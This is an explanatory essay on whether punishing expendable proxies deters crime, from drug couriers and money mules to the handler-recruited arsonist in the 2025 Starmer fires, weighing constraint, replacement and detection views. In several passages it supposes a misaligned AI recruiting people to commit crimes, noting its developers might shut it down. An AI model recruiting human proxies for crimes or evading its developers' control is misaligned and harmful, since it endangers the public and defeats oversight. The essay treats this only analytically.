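# Whether Punishment Deters Expendable Human Proxies, from Drug Couriers to People Recruited by an AI

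## Deterrence and the use of proxies

Deterrence is the prevention of crime by the threat of punishment. It depends on would-be offenders caring what may happen to them, and it is more complicated when one party (the recruiter) wants a crime committed and another (the proxy) commits it. The recruiter may be a person, a criminal organisation or a state, and could in principle be a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Traffickers send drugs with couriers, launderers move criminal proceeds through the bank accounts of money mules, and foreign states hire strangers online for sabotage. Many of these proxies are expendable, meaning the recruiter loses little if they are arrested or killed. Courts can punish the proxies they catch, but it is much less clear whether this affects the recruiter.

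### A case from London

In May 2025 Roman Lavrynovych, a 21-year-old Ukrainian living in London, set three fires within five days. He burned a car that had once belonged to Keir Starmer, the prime minister at the time, and then set fire to the front doors of two houses linked to Starmer while people slept inside. Nobody was hurt. A man he had never met, saved in his phone as "EL Money", had chosen the targets and promised him cash. According to the Central Criminal Court's *Sentencing Remarks* (2026), Lavrynovych neither knew nor cared whose car it was. The judge called him "a useful idiot" and sent him to prison for seven years. Stanislav Carpiuc, a friend who had found him a helper, was sentenced to two years.

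*A man who set fire to homes linked to Starmer* (Burrows, 2026) reported that EL, the handler, had escaped public blame or punishment, and that the police commander who first oversaw the investigation thought he was "likely to be in Russia". *Russia was behind arson attacks targeting PM, BBC reveals* (BBC News, 2026) presents evidence that EL is a young Russian diplomat, though no court has established who he is.

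EL also had other people he could use. *The Starmer arson plot*, an investigation by the British anti-extremism group Hope not Hate, describes him making similar cash-for-sabotage offers inside Ukraine in April 2025, while he was still grooming his London recruits. Another man, Illia Bilyk, has since pleaded guilty to vandalising London mosques, and *Russia paid a recruit to vandalize London mosques* (Thomas, 2026) notes that the BBC named the same suspected handler. This doesn't prove replacement, in which a new recruit takes an arrested proxy's place, because nothing shows that EL hired Bilyk after losing Lavrynovych. It does suggest that EL had several proxies available at once, which may be common among recruiters. *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia*, from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, describes one recruiter who enlisted at least a dozen people for sabotage in four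 EU countries in 2024.

### How a threat of punishment works

For a threat to prevent a crime, several things have to go right in order:

1. The law attaches a penalty to an act.
2. The person learns of the penalty and recognises the act in what he is about to do.
3. He believes that punishment is likely.
4. He weighs the punishment, discounted by its likelihood, against what he stands to gain.
5. He finds the gain too small and refrains.

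Criminologists call the effect of this threat on people who have not offended general deterrence. They describe punishment along three dimensions: certainty (the probability of punishment given the crime), severity (how harsh it is), and speed, or "celerity" (how soon it follows the crime). Nagin's *Deterrence* traces these dimensions to the eighteenth-century philosopher Cesare Beccaria and to Jeremy Bentham.

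Gary Becker's 1968 economic theory of crime gives the weighing in step 4 a simple form. If attitudes to risk are left aside, a person refrains when the chance of punishment, multiplied by its harm to him valued in money, is greater than the gain. EL offered £2,000 for burning the car. Someone who put the chance of punishment at one in ten would refuse if the punishment seemed worse to him than losing £20,000. If he put the chance at one in a thousand, the punishment would have to seem worse than losing £2 million.

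Deterrence depends on the offender's own estimate of *p*. *Perceptual Deterrence*, a research review by Tyler (2024), stresses that perceived risk often differs a good deal from actual risk, and that behaviour follows perceived risk. Lavrynovych is a clear example. When an online acquaintance warned him that there must be a catch, he answered, "It's england [sic], no one cares", according to *You attacked the home of a very high ranking individual*, The Moscow Times' analysis of the trial evidence. Police arrested him within hours of his last reassurance to his handler. His actual risk of arrest was high, but it didn't deter him because he was unaware of it.

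Apel's review of this literature, *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime*, concludes, however, that people have a general but imperfect knowledge of legal penalties and respond to changes in enforcement, especially for behaviour that touches them personally. A first-time arsonist who, like Lavrynovych, had never dealt with the police before has much less information about enforcement than a regular drunk driver, who has reason to notice a new checkpoint.

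Prison can also prevent crime without any of these five steps, through incapacitation, which means preventing offences by holding the offender. Lavrynovych, for example, cannot set fires in London while he is in prison. Incapacitation works equally well on someone who never thought about the law.

### Certainty and severity

The best-known result in this field is that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, set out the case in a 2013 review, which the US National Institute of Justice turned into a short guide for policymakers. The guide, *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), calls this certainty "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment".

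Nagin later narrowed the principle from the certainty of punishment to the certainty of *apprehension*, because almost all the evidence concerns whether police catch the offender. The certainty of punishment is that probability multiplied by the probabilities that prosecutors then bring charges, that a court convicts, and that it imposes the sanction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police catch three offenders in ten, prosecutors charge eight in ten of those caught, courts convict eight in ten of those charged, and half of those convicted go to prison. An offender's chance of prison is then a little under 10 per cent. Apprehension may deter partly because arrest alone has consequences that no statute mentions, such as the anger of family and the loss of a job.

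On severity he relies on five studies, and they are worth going through because they do not all point the same way:

- In California, people with two "strikes" faced 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20 per cent lower than that of similar people whose second trial had ended in conviction for a lesser offence.
- In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crimes by people with felony records had no apparent effect on gun homicide.
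- In Florida, offending barely moved at the age of 18, when young people pass to the harsher adult courts.
- A national survey of young American men found that their own estimate of the chance of jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points at the age of majority. Their self-reported offending showed no convincing change.
- In a randomised trial with people who owed court fines, the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive to pay.

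Nagin interprets these results as diminishing returns. Introducing a short, nearly certain jail term where there was none changes behaviour, while adding years to an already long sentence changes it slightly or not at all.

The evidence on policing is stronger. When terror alerts put more officers on the Mall in Washington, crime there fell. In a randomised experiment, doubling patrols at the addresses with the most crime cut calls about crime by 6 to 13 per cent. Nagin thinks most of this effect comes from police acting as "sentinels", whose visible presence discourages offending, and much less from detective work afterwards. Sentinels can deter a proxy who sees them, but the recruiter is elsewhere and can send the proxy to a quiet road at night, where police are less likely to be.

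More recent reviewers keep the ranking but qualify it. Tyler puts certainty first, speed second and severity last, but stresses that the whole effect is weak. In one study of drug laws, differences in perceived risk explained about five per cent of the variation in drug use. He also cites an estimate that a risk below about 30 per cent has little or no influence on behaviour. If that is even roughly right, the risk perceived by a recruit who thinks that "no one cares" is far below the threshold, and a longer sentence would add little deterrence because the recruit sees almost no chance of receiving it.

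Mears and Stafford (2026) argue in *Deterrence* that criminologists know little about when legal sanctions deter. Every real punishment combines some degree of certainty, severity and speed, so a study of sentence length measures the effect of length only at the level of certainty that existed where the study was done. Severity might matter a great deal once certainty passes some threshold. Mears and Stafford conclude that no sanction has a single deterrent effect. Their replacement theory has not yet been tested, but the objection is a good one, and it is a reason not to treat "certainty beats severity" as a law of human nature. It is a much weaker argument for giving long sentences to proxies who expect never to be caught, since the certainty they perceive is below any such threshold.

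### Three kinds of proxy

The chain can break at different links, and it helps to know which one has broken.

Deterrence of ignorant proxies fails at step 2, because they do not perceive a crime. Petro Pochynok, the helper whom Carpiuc found, agreed to meet Lavrynovych in north London, and the Central Criminal Court found that he did not know what he would be helping with. When Lavrynovych handed him a phone and asked him to film the burning car, Pochynok put the phone down after two seconds and ran. Nobody can say whether he ran from fear of the law or from horror. Either way, a longer sentence could not have deterred him before the car was alight.

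For desperate proxies, deterrence fails at step 4 because the gain outweighs the risk. Lavrynovych was so short of money that he could not always feed himself properly, and he wanted to send some to his father, who needed medical treatment in Ukraine. The £2,000 was worth far more to him than it would be to someone with savings, so *g* was large and the threat had to be larger to deter him. But desperation was only one of several reasons that deterrence failed in his case. He also misjudged the risk, the judge accepted that his intellectual functioning was low, and by his own account in court, as Burrows reports, EL had threatened him in case he refused.

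Convinced proxies may fully understand the law and the odds, but they accept the penalty for the sake of a cause, or even welcome it, so *c* shrinks or changes sign. Terrorism is the usual example, and EL's London recruits provide none. Tyler concludes that calculations of cost and benefit are not usually the central factor in terrorism, but warns that the research is not well developed.

### Deterrable and undeterrable people

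Criminologists noticed long ago that threats do not work on everyone. They distinguish deterrence, the process of weighing risk against reward, from deterrability, a person's ability and willingness to do that weighing. In *Identifying "Deterrable" Offenders*, Pogarsky (2002) asked 412 undergraduates to imagine that they had been drinking and had to decide whether to drive home. Whatever the penalty, "acute conformists" would obey the law and "incorrigible" people would break it, while only "deterrable" people adjusted to the threat. He classed 62 per cent as deterrable, 21 per cent as acute conformists and 17 per cent as incorrigible, so 38 per cent appeared unresponsive to the threat.

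These were students answering a hypothetical question about a common offence. Bouffard, Exum and Niebuhr (2018), in *Examining the stability and predictors of deterrability across multiple offense types*, applied the same method to 428 convicted felons, using scenarios of drunk driving, aggravated assault and robbery. They classified each inmate separately for each scenario, which seems right because the same man might be deterrable when it comes to robbing a shop but incorrigible when it comes to fighting.

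A recruiter changes how the typology applies in two ways. Surveys of this kind take people more or less as they come, whereas a recruiter can choose those whom the threat affects least. A finding that most people are deterrable therefore offers little reassurance, because the recruiter can look for the few who are not. The typology also depends on everyone understanding that the act is a crime, and a recruiter can deceive people about that. An acute conformist, the person least likely to knowingly break the law, can carry a parcel as well as anyone if he believes the recruiter's story.

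### Deterring the proxy and constraining the recruiter

Deterring someone who acts alone is nearly the same as preventing the crime, but a recruiter can still get the crime done after one recruit is deterred. In the London case, the plan for the first fire involved three young men. Carpiuc declined to take part himself and Pochynok ran away. Whatever their reasons, the car still burned, because EL needed only one of the three to go through with it.

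Arresting a proxy whom no threat would have deterred can still stop the work, through incapacitation alone, if the recruiter has no one else. How often this happens depends on how readily recruiters can replace the people they lose. Tyler cites an estimate that locking up offenders lowers the general crime rate by only around six per cent, because in most cases someone else takes up the opportunity, as a new dealer does when an old one goes to prison. That estimate covers crime in general, but a recruiter who is actively looking for the next person would probably fill the gap at least as fast, provided that willing people are easy to find.

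Even expendable proxies are not always easy to find. According to The Moscow Times' analysis, EL did not want Lavrynovych caught, because that would mean losing a proxy who had already proved compliant. EL had been giving him tasks since the autumn of 2024, starting with posters and graffiti and moving on to vandalism. After the fires, EL told him to wipe his data, throw away his clothes and leave London. When proxies are arrested, the recruiter loses the time spent finding and testing them, and sometimes the operation as well.

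Punishment might also constrain a recruiter by making proxies more expensive. If proxies fear arrest more, they should demand more money, and a recruiter on a budget can then afford fewer crimes. But this only works on recruiters who pay. EL had paid for the early, minor jobs, which presumably made his later promises believable, but Lavrynovych never received the money for the fires.

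## Three views on punishing the people who act

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that recruiters use people they are willing to lose, but they disagree about what follows from that. Ministers and commentators who want harsher sentences think that punishing proxies makes them scarcer, more expensive and less competent, which limits what the recruiter can do (the constraint view). Penal reformers reply that recruiters replace the people they lose, so long sentences fall on those least to blame and change nothing (the replacement view). Supporters of the detection view care more about the arrest than the sentence, because a proxy gives somebody a chance to notice an operation and stop it. Many people hold parts of more than one view.

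### The constraint view

The argument goes like this:

1. A recruiter who stays out of reach cannot get the crime done without proxies.
2. Most proxies know that they are breaking the law, and they weigh the risk against the reward.
3. When the penalty rises, some refuse, some ask for more money, and the people still willing tend to be worse at the job.
4. The recruiter cannot cheaply make up for this, and so gets less done.

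Singapore's politicians defended the first two premises when they decided to cane people who help scammers. Tan Wu Meng, the member of parliament who proposed it, said that being a money mule is "not a crime of passion" and takes some thought. Christine Tan (2025), in *Would caning scammers and money mules reduce the number of scam cases?*, quotes him imagining mules who ask themselves how likely they are to be caught and what would happen if they were. Sim (2025), in *Second Reading of the Criminal Law (Miscellaneous Amendments) Bill*, argued for the government that scammers need bank accounts, SIM cards and logins to Singapore's digital identity system, so crippling that supply would make scamming much harder. This argument doesn't depend on the scammers themselves fearing punishment.

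One member objected that mules often come from vulnerable backgrounds and act out of financial hardship. Sim answered that hardship does not justify crime, and that protecting victims means deterring mules with "sufficiently stiff penalties". She accepted that the law should not punish people whom scammers have genuinely deceived. But the bill allowed caning for some people who did not know how their SIM card or login would be used, unless they could prove they had taken reasonable steps to prevent misuse. Such a rule might deter some ignorant proxies by giving careless people a reason to ask questions.

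Oded Ailam, a former head of counterterrorism at Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, makes a similar argument about Israelis who spy for Iran. In *Betrayal Pays* (2026), published by the Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs (JCFA), a research institute, he complains that a judge gave a man three years when prosecutors had wanted seven, and says such leniency turns treason into "a calculated risk". He wants a mandatory minimum of twenty years for serious espionage. Israeli prosecutors have also asked the Supreme Court to lengthen an eight-year sentence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Iran Spy Appeal*.

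However, Ailam's own description of Iran's methods makes the fourth premise hard to defend. In JCFA's *This Is How Iran Recruited Dozens of Israeli Spies* (2025), he calls the recruits "disposable tools", puts the cost of finding each one at virtually zero, and says that a one per cent response to a thousand messages is good enough for Tehran. If harsher sentences frightened off half of those ten people, Iran could send another thousand messages. A smaller pool of willing people constrains a recruiter only if searching it takes money or time or risks exposure.

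The claim that punishment leaves recruiters with worse help has slightly better support. Mark Dubowitz, chief executive of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, described Iran's Israeli recruits in a comment published by FDD (2025) as "disaffected misfits, most too fringe to do real damage". This fits the constraint view. But if Israeli sentences are as light as Ailam says, fear of them can hardly have kept better recruits away. Recruiters would also end up with such people if they hired strangers without vetting them.

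English judges developed a version of the argument that deals directly with selection, the recruiter's habit of choosing people on whom threats have little effect. The Court of Appeal's *Quinn & Ors, R v* (2009) concerned four people who came off a Caribbean cruise with about 20 kilograms of powder containing cocaine strapped to their bodies. All four counted as people of good character, and one was 19. The judges reasoned that organisers often pick couriers of good character, or people whose age, finances or circumstances make them vulnerable, so a court can give these factors only limited weight. A Northern Irish judgment published by Judiciary NI states more bluntly that smugglers choose people who can tell "a sob story", and that the courts have had to "harden their hearts".

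Sparing the poor and the sick would give traffickers a reason to hire more of them if it made them easier to recruit or to keep quiet. Leniency should not otherwise affect a trafficker's choice, because he does not serve the courier's sentence. For it to make recruitment or silence easier to secure, couriers must have some idea of what the courts do.

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) says that drug traffickers keep their loads below the weight that brings a death sentence. *Singapore*, a report by Hands Off Cain, which campaigns against the death penalty, gives figures cited by K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister. In the four years after 1990, the average weight of opium trafficked fell by 66 per cent, and the probability that a trafficker would bring in more than 500 grams of cannabis, the threshold for the death penalty, fell by 15 to 19 percentage points. Shanmugam called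 this "restrictive deterrence": people go on offending but limit what they do. If the effect is real, a recruiter needs more trips to move the same quantity, and each trip is another chance of arrest. But the average load can fall without any fall in the total amount trafficked. The figures also concern the death penalty, so they are weak evidence about whether ten years in prison deters more than five.

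### The replacement view

The fullest official statement of the opposing case came from the Sentencing Advisory Panel, a statutory body of judges, police, prison and probation staff, academics and lay members that advised on sentencing in England and Wales. In 2009 it opened a consultation on drug offences. The courts had made deterrence the main purpose of sentencing for trafficking. As a result, according to *Law Reform without Legislative Reform* (Harris, 2010), people convicted of importing or exporting drugs received 84 months on average, compared with 79.7 months for rape and 50.1 months for wounding or causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

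The Panel found an "absence of evidence to substantiate the effectiveness of the current approach". Research suggested that potential offenders respond more to the perceived risk of being caught and convicted than to the likely sentence. The Panel reasoned that if longer sentences do not deter, a sentence should reflect the seriousness of the offence, meaning the harm done and the offender's culpability. It considered couriers' culpability low because their pay was generally insignificant beside the profits of others in the supply chain, and they tended to know nothing of the wider organisation. The Panel's press notice, republished as Wired-Gov's *Panel Consults on Sentencing for Drug Offences* (2009), added that people at the top of the chain "totally disregarded" what happened to couriers.

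The original proposal was to treat couriers in general as "subordinates", with lower sentences to match. Some of the 51 respondents objected that couriers were critical to the trade and that not all of them fitted one description. The Sentencing Advisory Panel's *Sentencing for Drug Offences* (2010), its final advice, therefore reserved the subordinate role for a courier who:

- became involved through naivety and was poor or disadvantaged,
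- acted mainly from "need rather than greed",
- carried the drugs on or in the body or in luggage, and
- had no known history of such work.

Harris estimated that the advice could have cut some couriers' sentences by up to 40 per cent. The cut would have been smaller for many, because the quantity of drugs still affected the sentence. One study put the average load of couriers who swallow cocaine at 400 grams, which fell in a sentencing band starting at five years.

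The Panel still wanted to constrain organisers. Its consultation paper cited research suggesting that "drug barons" worry more about losing their assets than about prison, and proposed that courts confiscate those assets more often. But in its final advice, the Panel dropped the expectation of a confiscation order from most of its guidelines and asked for research into whether such orders work.

Harris, a lawyer at the drug charity Release, concluded that the review had shown deterrence to be "without evidence-base and ineffective". That goes further than the Panel, which was discussing the length of sentences, not whether to punish couriers at all. A lack of evidence that long sentences deter also does not show that they fail to. Still, Transform, a drug-policy reform group, had some reason to be annoyed in its post *New consultation on drug sentencing guidelines* (2009) that the government,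 when asked about the benefits of deterrence, restated its "belief" in them.

*Sentencing Drugs Mules* (2012), an article from the London solicitors' association LCCSA, explains that the Sentencing Council, which replaced the Panel, broadly adopted the Panel's approach to couriers but set considerably longer sentences than the Panel had proposed. The new guideline took effect in February 2012. The average sentence for importing or exporting the most serious class of drugs fell from about 90 months to 72 that year, then rose to 85 in 2013. *Shorter sentences for drug mules*, by Fleetwood, Radcliffe and Stevens, found that nearly three quarters of those in a "lesser" role received four years or less, while about a tenth still received very long sentences because of the weight of drugs they had carried.

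Much of the evidence for the replacement view comes from Jennifer Fleetwood, a criminologist who studies couriers. In *Sentencing reform for drug trafficking in England and Wales*, she reports that most couriers act because of poverty and financial pressure, and some because of violence or threats. Four in five people convicted of drug trafficking there had no previous convictions. She also warns that there is no typical courier, since some have jobs, visas and good reasons to travel. She and her co-authors add that few couriers know what they are carrying. A sentence based on weight therefore punishes the courier for the recruiter's decision. Self-employed smugglers often carry less than couriers who work for others, and so receive shorter sentences.

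Fleetwood and colleagues also report that some researchers think couriers carry too little of the drug supply for catching them to have much effect on price or availability. If so, harsh punishment may be mostly symbolic. Even if every courier refused, the drugs would arrive some other way. Gloria Lai of the International Drug Policy Consortium, a network of reform groups, has written that the death penalty does not reduce the flow of drugs. Singapore's *Statement by the Ministry of Home Affairs* (2022) disputes this.

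The reformers' argument has two factual premises and a moral one. The factual premises are that sentence length hardly affects the people who act, because they are misled, poor, under pressure or committed to a cause, and that the recruiter can replace them. The moral premise is that punishment should be in proportion to blame. The reformers conclude that long sentences for proxies are both useless and unjust, but someone who believed that long sentences deter couriers could still oppose them as unjust. The judges in the cruise case accepted the deterrent reasoning and still cut the sentences from 12 years to ten and a half, partly because couriers' terms had to stay in proportion to what the organisers would deserve, "if ever the real organisers were brought to justice".

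### The detection view

Supporters of the detection view cite the finding that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. They also point out that a distant recruiter has to find proxies, instruct them and usually pay them, and that each step gives the person approached, a relative, a bank or a messaging platform a chance to notice. An arrest or a report before the act prevents the harm even if nobody was deterred. They conclude that governments should focus on stopping proxies before they act, and that extra years in prison add little.

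Avi Davidi, a researcher at the Jerusalem Institute for Strategy and Security, takes roughly this position on Iranian recruitment. In an interview with Kasnett in *Iran's new espionage playbook*, he called for ways for Israelis to report an approach by a foreign agent without fear of prosecution, for work with community leaders, and for cooperation with social media companies to disrupt recruitment as it happens. He also wants the authorities to publicise real arrests and prosecutions as "cautionary tales", because he still expects people to be deterred by seeing that others were caught.

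Israel's experience shows that authorities can stop plots even when they have failed to deter the people who join them. In Ynet's *Dozens of Israelis accused of spying for Iran, but only one jailed*, a police commander said that hardly a week passed without a new arrest, so the earlier arrests plainly had not deterred everyone. Yet according to FDD, the authorities foiled most of the plots before they did any real damage.

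Catching a proxy does not necessarily expose the recruiter. The four cruise passengers never identified the people they were working for, and the Panel's typical courier would have had little to tell. A proxy's phone may be more useful than a confession. Elimelech Stern, an Israeli convicted of contact with a foreign agent, handed over his phone when he was arrested, according to his lawyer.

Efforts to punish more severely can delay punishment and make detection harder. An Israeli security official told Ynet that spies should face "harsher and faster punishment", but the state attorney has told prosecutors to refuse plea deals in cases linked to Iran. That policy is meant to secure longer sentences, but it also prolongs trials. Long sentences may also discourage reporting, since a recruit who begins to suspect that he has committed a crime has more to lose by going to the police.

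On the other hand, heavy penalties might help investigators even if they deter nobody, because someone who faces ten years in prison has more reason to accept an offer of leniency than someone who faces one. This requires that proxies know they can get a lighter sentence by cooperating and have something useful to offer. When two members of Singapore's parliament asked whether mules who came forward as informants could receive lighter punishment, Sim replied that courts could already take cooperation into account.

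### Where the views part

Five questions separate the three positions. The table sets out what one would expect to find if each view were right.

| Question | If punishment constrains the recruiter | If recruiters replace their losses | If detection does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do proxies know and weigh the risk? | Most do, and they react to heavier penalties. | Many do not know, or cannot afford to refuse. | They react to a visible chance of arrest, and very little to sentence length. |
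| Do harsher penalties reduce supply? | Fewer people accept, pay rises and the work gets worse. | Offending stays about the same while prison terms grow. | Supply falls only where arrests, reports or blocked payments also increase. |
| Does commitment to a cause defeat the threat? | Only among a hard core; heavier penalties still put off the half-committed. | Yes, and harsh treatment may cause backlash, meaning more offending in response. | Yes, but tip-offs and early arrests still stop attacks. |
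| Can a recruiter out of reach go on replacing people? | Only at a rising cost. | Yes, at much the same cost as before. | Only until investigators find and close the channel it recruits through. |
| Does an AI recruiter differ in kind? | No: it still needs people, and people still fear prison. | It makes things worse, by finding unsuspecting or desperate people more cheaply. | No: it still has to contact and pay people where others can notice. |

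Accounts differ on how much the proxies understood. The police commander who spoke to Ynet said that in 99 per cent of cases the suspects knew they were dealing with an Iranian entity. New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran* (2026), summarising a Haaretz investigation, says that nearly all the recruits came from poor or marginalised backgrounds and that most were "clueless". Both accounts could be true, because a recruit may know who is paying him but have no idea how likely arrest is or how long the sentence would be.

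The pay that proxies demand would be a better test of whether punishment reduces their supply than the number of arrests or convictions. Those counts are a poor guide because they rise when police try harder as well as when more people offend. If pay stays the same after a law becomes harsher, the law probably hasn't made proxies much more afraid.

Commitment to a cause weakens the threat of prison, but people willing to go to prison for a cause are presumably rarer than people who want a few hundred pounds. Believers may be impossible to deter but also hard to replace, so if a recruiter depends on them, locking them up may do more good than threatening them.

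How easily a recruiter can replace people must depend on the job. Almost anyone can put up a poster, and Ailam's account of nearly free recruitment fits that kind of work. But EL, the handler in the London arson case, had spent months testing Lavrynovych on small tasks and did not want to lose him. Arrests would probably hurt recruiters most when the job needs skill, nerve or trust.

An AI recruiter's immunity from prison doesn't by itself make it a different kind of problem, because a foreign intelligence officer who never leaves home is nearly as safe, and the three views already disagree about him. It would be a different kind of problem if it could find and persuade people more cheaply than any human organisation could, or if it had none of the weak points that human recruiters have. Unlike a drug baron, a misaligned AI has no house to lose, but its developers might shut it down, and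 it would still depend on computers and accounts that other people control.

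## Whether drug couriers know and weigh the risk

A longer sentence can deter a drug courier only if he knows he is carrying drugs, has some idea of the penalty, and minds it enough to refuse the job or ask for more money. Trials are little help in establishing this, because defendants have good reason to claim ignorance whether or not they knew. Pay is better evidence, because if couriers earn more for loads that carry longer sentences, someone in the trade is taking the sentences into account.

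### Pay on the California border

Bjerk and Mason (2014), in *The Market for Mules*, looked for this pattern in federal arrests at the border crossings between Mexico and California. When officers find drugs in a car there, a federal agent interviews the driver and writes a statement for the court that lists the drug, its weight and, if the driver talks, what he expected to earn. Bjerk and Mason collected these statements from the second half of 2006 through 2010 and took the sentence in each case from the court docket.

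Sixty-four per cent of the suspects confessed on arrest, and most of those reported their pay. The median was $1,313 in 2010 prices, generally for a day's work. A tenth reported about $500 or less, and another tenth about $3,000 or more. At the median rate, a courier making a little over two trips a month would earn as much as an American truck driver with a few years' experience.

Economists expect a dangerous job to pay more than an otherwise identical safe one, because informed workers would otherwise all choose the safe job. They call the difference a compensating wage differential. The theory suits smuggling by car well, because driving across the border takes the same work whatever the car contains. Bjerk and Mason still saw reasons why pay might not rise with risk. Recruiters might bargain separately with each courier, so that there was no going rate. Couriers might be desperate enough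 to accept a flat fee for any load. Or the chance of capture might be so small that couriers didn't care about the sentence.

For cocaine and methamphetamine, pay did follow the sentences judges actually gave. It rose with the weight of the load at first, then levelled off at about the same weights as average sentences did. The advisory federal sentencing guidelines have no such plateau over these weights. For 15 kilograms or more of methamphetamine, they recommended about 20 to 24 years even for someone with almost no criminal record. Couriers with loads that size received about five years on average, because a "safety valve" in the law spares cooperative defendants with little or no record from the mandatory minimum.

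Bjerk and Mason found that, after controlling for weight, each extra year of expected sentence was associated with $1,205 more pay for carrying cocaine and $1,401 more for methamphetamine. The expected sentence is the average for people caught with a similar load, and doesn't account for the chance of not being caught.

They also considered whether recruiters simply pay a share of the drugs' value. They could not rule this out, but by their estimates the value of a cocaine load keeps rising almost in a straight line with its weight, while pay does not. Pay also did not differ detectably between men and women, or between American and Mexican citizens. Average income on the Mexican side of the border was less than half that on the American side, so Mexican couriers should probably have earned less if recruiters could pay poorer people less.

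Confession rates are another sign that couriers knew roughly what they were carrying. For each extra year of expected sentence, the share who confessed fell by about three percentage points. Couriers who didn't know what was in the car would have had no reason to confess less often when the load carried a longer sentence, unless agents had told them what they had found. Bjerk and Mason reject that explanation, and Mason had been a federal prosecutor in the district.

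### The price of a year in prison

These figures give a rough idea of how much money a courier would want for spending a year in prison. Suppose he cares only about averages and is no more afraid of a gamble than of a certain loss of the same average size. Call the chance of capture on one trip *p*, and the sum he would want for one certain year in prison *v*. An extra year on the sentence then costs him *p* × *v* on average, and he will want that much more pay:

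extra pay = *p* × *v*, so *v* = extra pay ÷ *p*

Bjerk and Mason put the chance of capture at roughly 5 to 10 per cent. If couriers receive an extra $1,200 for risking another year in prison, the implied pay for a year they were certain to serve is $24,000 at a 5 per cent chance of capture and $12,000 at 10 per cent. Bjerk and Mason use 7.5 per cent and get $16,000, close to the average annual income on the Mexican side of the border. This would make sense if couriers mainly want to make up for the wages they would lose in prison.

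The chance of capture is also an estimate. American agencies estimated that several hundred tonnes of cocaine left for the United States in 2007. After subtracting what officials seized on the way, Bjerk and Mason estimated that about 362 tonnes reached the Mexican border, where officers seized 11 tonnes, or about 3 per cent. That rate would raise the price of a year in prison to $40,000. Bjerk and Mason think officers find marijuana more often because it is bulkier and smells more.

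The $1,200 is for one additional year, and multiplying it by the whole sentence gives more than couriers earned. Cocaine couriers in the study faced a little under four years on average, which at $1,200 a year would mean over $4,000 in pay for the risk alone, but they earned about $2,200 in total. Even if all of that was for the risk of prison, it came to about $600 for each year of the sentence they faced, or $6,000 to $12,000 for a year they were certain to serve. Either couriers mind the later years more than the early ones, which seems odd, or the estimate is too high. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for cocaine from about $50 to nearly $2,400.

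A small risk on each trip also adds up. A courier would need about 27 trips a year at median pay to earn a truck driver's salary. If each trip carried an independent 5 per cent chance of capture, he would have a 75 per cent chance of being caught within the year. At 10 per cent per trip, that chance would rise to 94 per cent. Couriers who think about one trip at a time can therefore regard the work as fairly safe, even though anyone who makes a living from it should expect to go to prison.

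### What the pay figures leave out

Bjerk and Mason had pay figures for only about half of their cases. The rest include everyone who denied the charge or stayed silent, and any driver who knew nothing about the drugs would be among them. The study therefore mostly describes people who admitted smuggling. Although it can show that many couriers knew what they were doing, we can't use it to estimate how many did not.

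It also covers only couriers whom officers caught, and nobody checked what they said about their pay. A courier might exaggerate his pay to seem important enough for a cooperation deal, or understate it for fear that the officers would demand a bribe. Those who refused to talk tended to have loads that carry heavier punishment, so Bjerk and Mason suspect that the reported figures understate what couriers earn overall.

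Marijuana couriers' pay, by contrast, had no clear link with the expected sentence, but it rose with weight, by about $420 for an extra 50 kilograms. Bjerk and Mason suggest that these couriers worried more about being caught than about the length of the sentence. This is reasonable, since marijuana sentences were nearly always under two years and the loads varied greatly in weight.

But the risk of prison does not easily explain what couriers were paid for different drugs. A marijuana load with an expected sentence of one year paid about as much as a methamphetamine load with an expected sentence of four and a half years. For the risk of prison to explain this, officers would have to catch marijuana couriers four and a half times as often. Perhaps they do, because of the smell, but nobody has measured how often couriers of each drug are caught.

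The whole result is also a correlation across loads. No legislature lengthened sentences for just one group of couriers, which would have let economists measure the effect on pay. Recruiters could, for example, be giving the riskiest loads to people they trust and paying them more for being trustworthy, which would produce the same correlation.

Couriers' pay can reflect the risk of punishment even if not every courier has studied sentencing. If enough experienced people turn down offers that pay too little for the risk, recruiters have to raise the rate for dangerous loads, and a newcomer receives the higher rate without knowing why. The study supports the view that enough couriers know the risk to affect the price.

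### Couriers who do not know

Couriers in American smuggling trials often claim they did not know about the drugs, and Bjerk and Mason cite five federal appeals as examples. Some of these couriers are surely lying. Prison interviews are a little more informative because a convicted courier has less to gain from lying, but the interviews have weaknesses too.

The Sentencing Council's *Drug 'mules'* (2011) draws on interviews with twelve women in three English prisons about how they became involved in bringing drugs into the country. Most said that when they landed, they did not know they were carrying drugs. Several had been suspicious on the way, and one had asked her friend whether she would be carrying any. Another knew that her package was illegal but thought it held something less harmful than drugs. In most cases, a relative, a friend or a friend of a friend had made the arrangements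 or paid for the trip.

The few who smuggled knowingly had not thought much about prison either. One, an African woman in her forties, wanted money for a legal fight to recover her kidnapped son. The traffickers promised her about £2,600. She had not heard of anyone getting caught, and told the interviewers that she would not have gone if she had expected to be caught. Customs found five kilograms of cocaine in her suitcase, and a court sentenced her to six and a half years in prison.

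However, she had refused to swallow the drugs because a friend who did so had suffered stomach problems. Others refused for similar reasons. So at least some of these women weighed risks and turned down part of the job when they had heard of it going wrong for someone else, but they had heard no such stories about British courts.

Twelve interviews cannot establish what proportion of couriers are deceived, especially since the prisons and a charity chose whom to invite and nobody verified the women's accounts. The interviews still show how someone can board a plane without having considered the threat of a sentence.

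The reformers rely on work on couriers by the criminologist Fleetwood, who spent more than a year visiting prisons in Ecuador and spoke to both couriers and recruiters. In a 2025 article for The Conversation, she explains that whoever finances the drugs chooses the type, the quantity and the destination. Couriers typically do not know which drug they are carrying or how much, and recruiters mislead many of them about the destination. Some do not know that they are carrying drugs at all.

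These kinds of ignorance affect deterrence differently. Someone who thinks she is taking a friend's suitcase home doesn't know she is carrying drugs, so the threat of punishment can't deter her. Someone who knows that the suitcase holds drugs can fear prison, but she can't work out her likely sentence where it depends on a weight that only the recruiter knows. She might assume the worst and demand a high price, or she might equally believe the recruiter when he says the amount is small.

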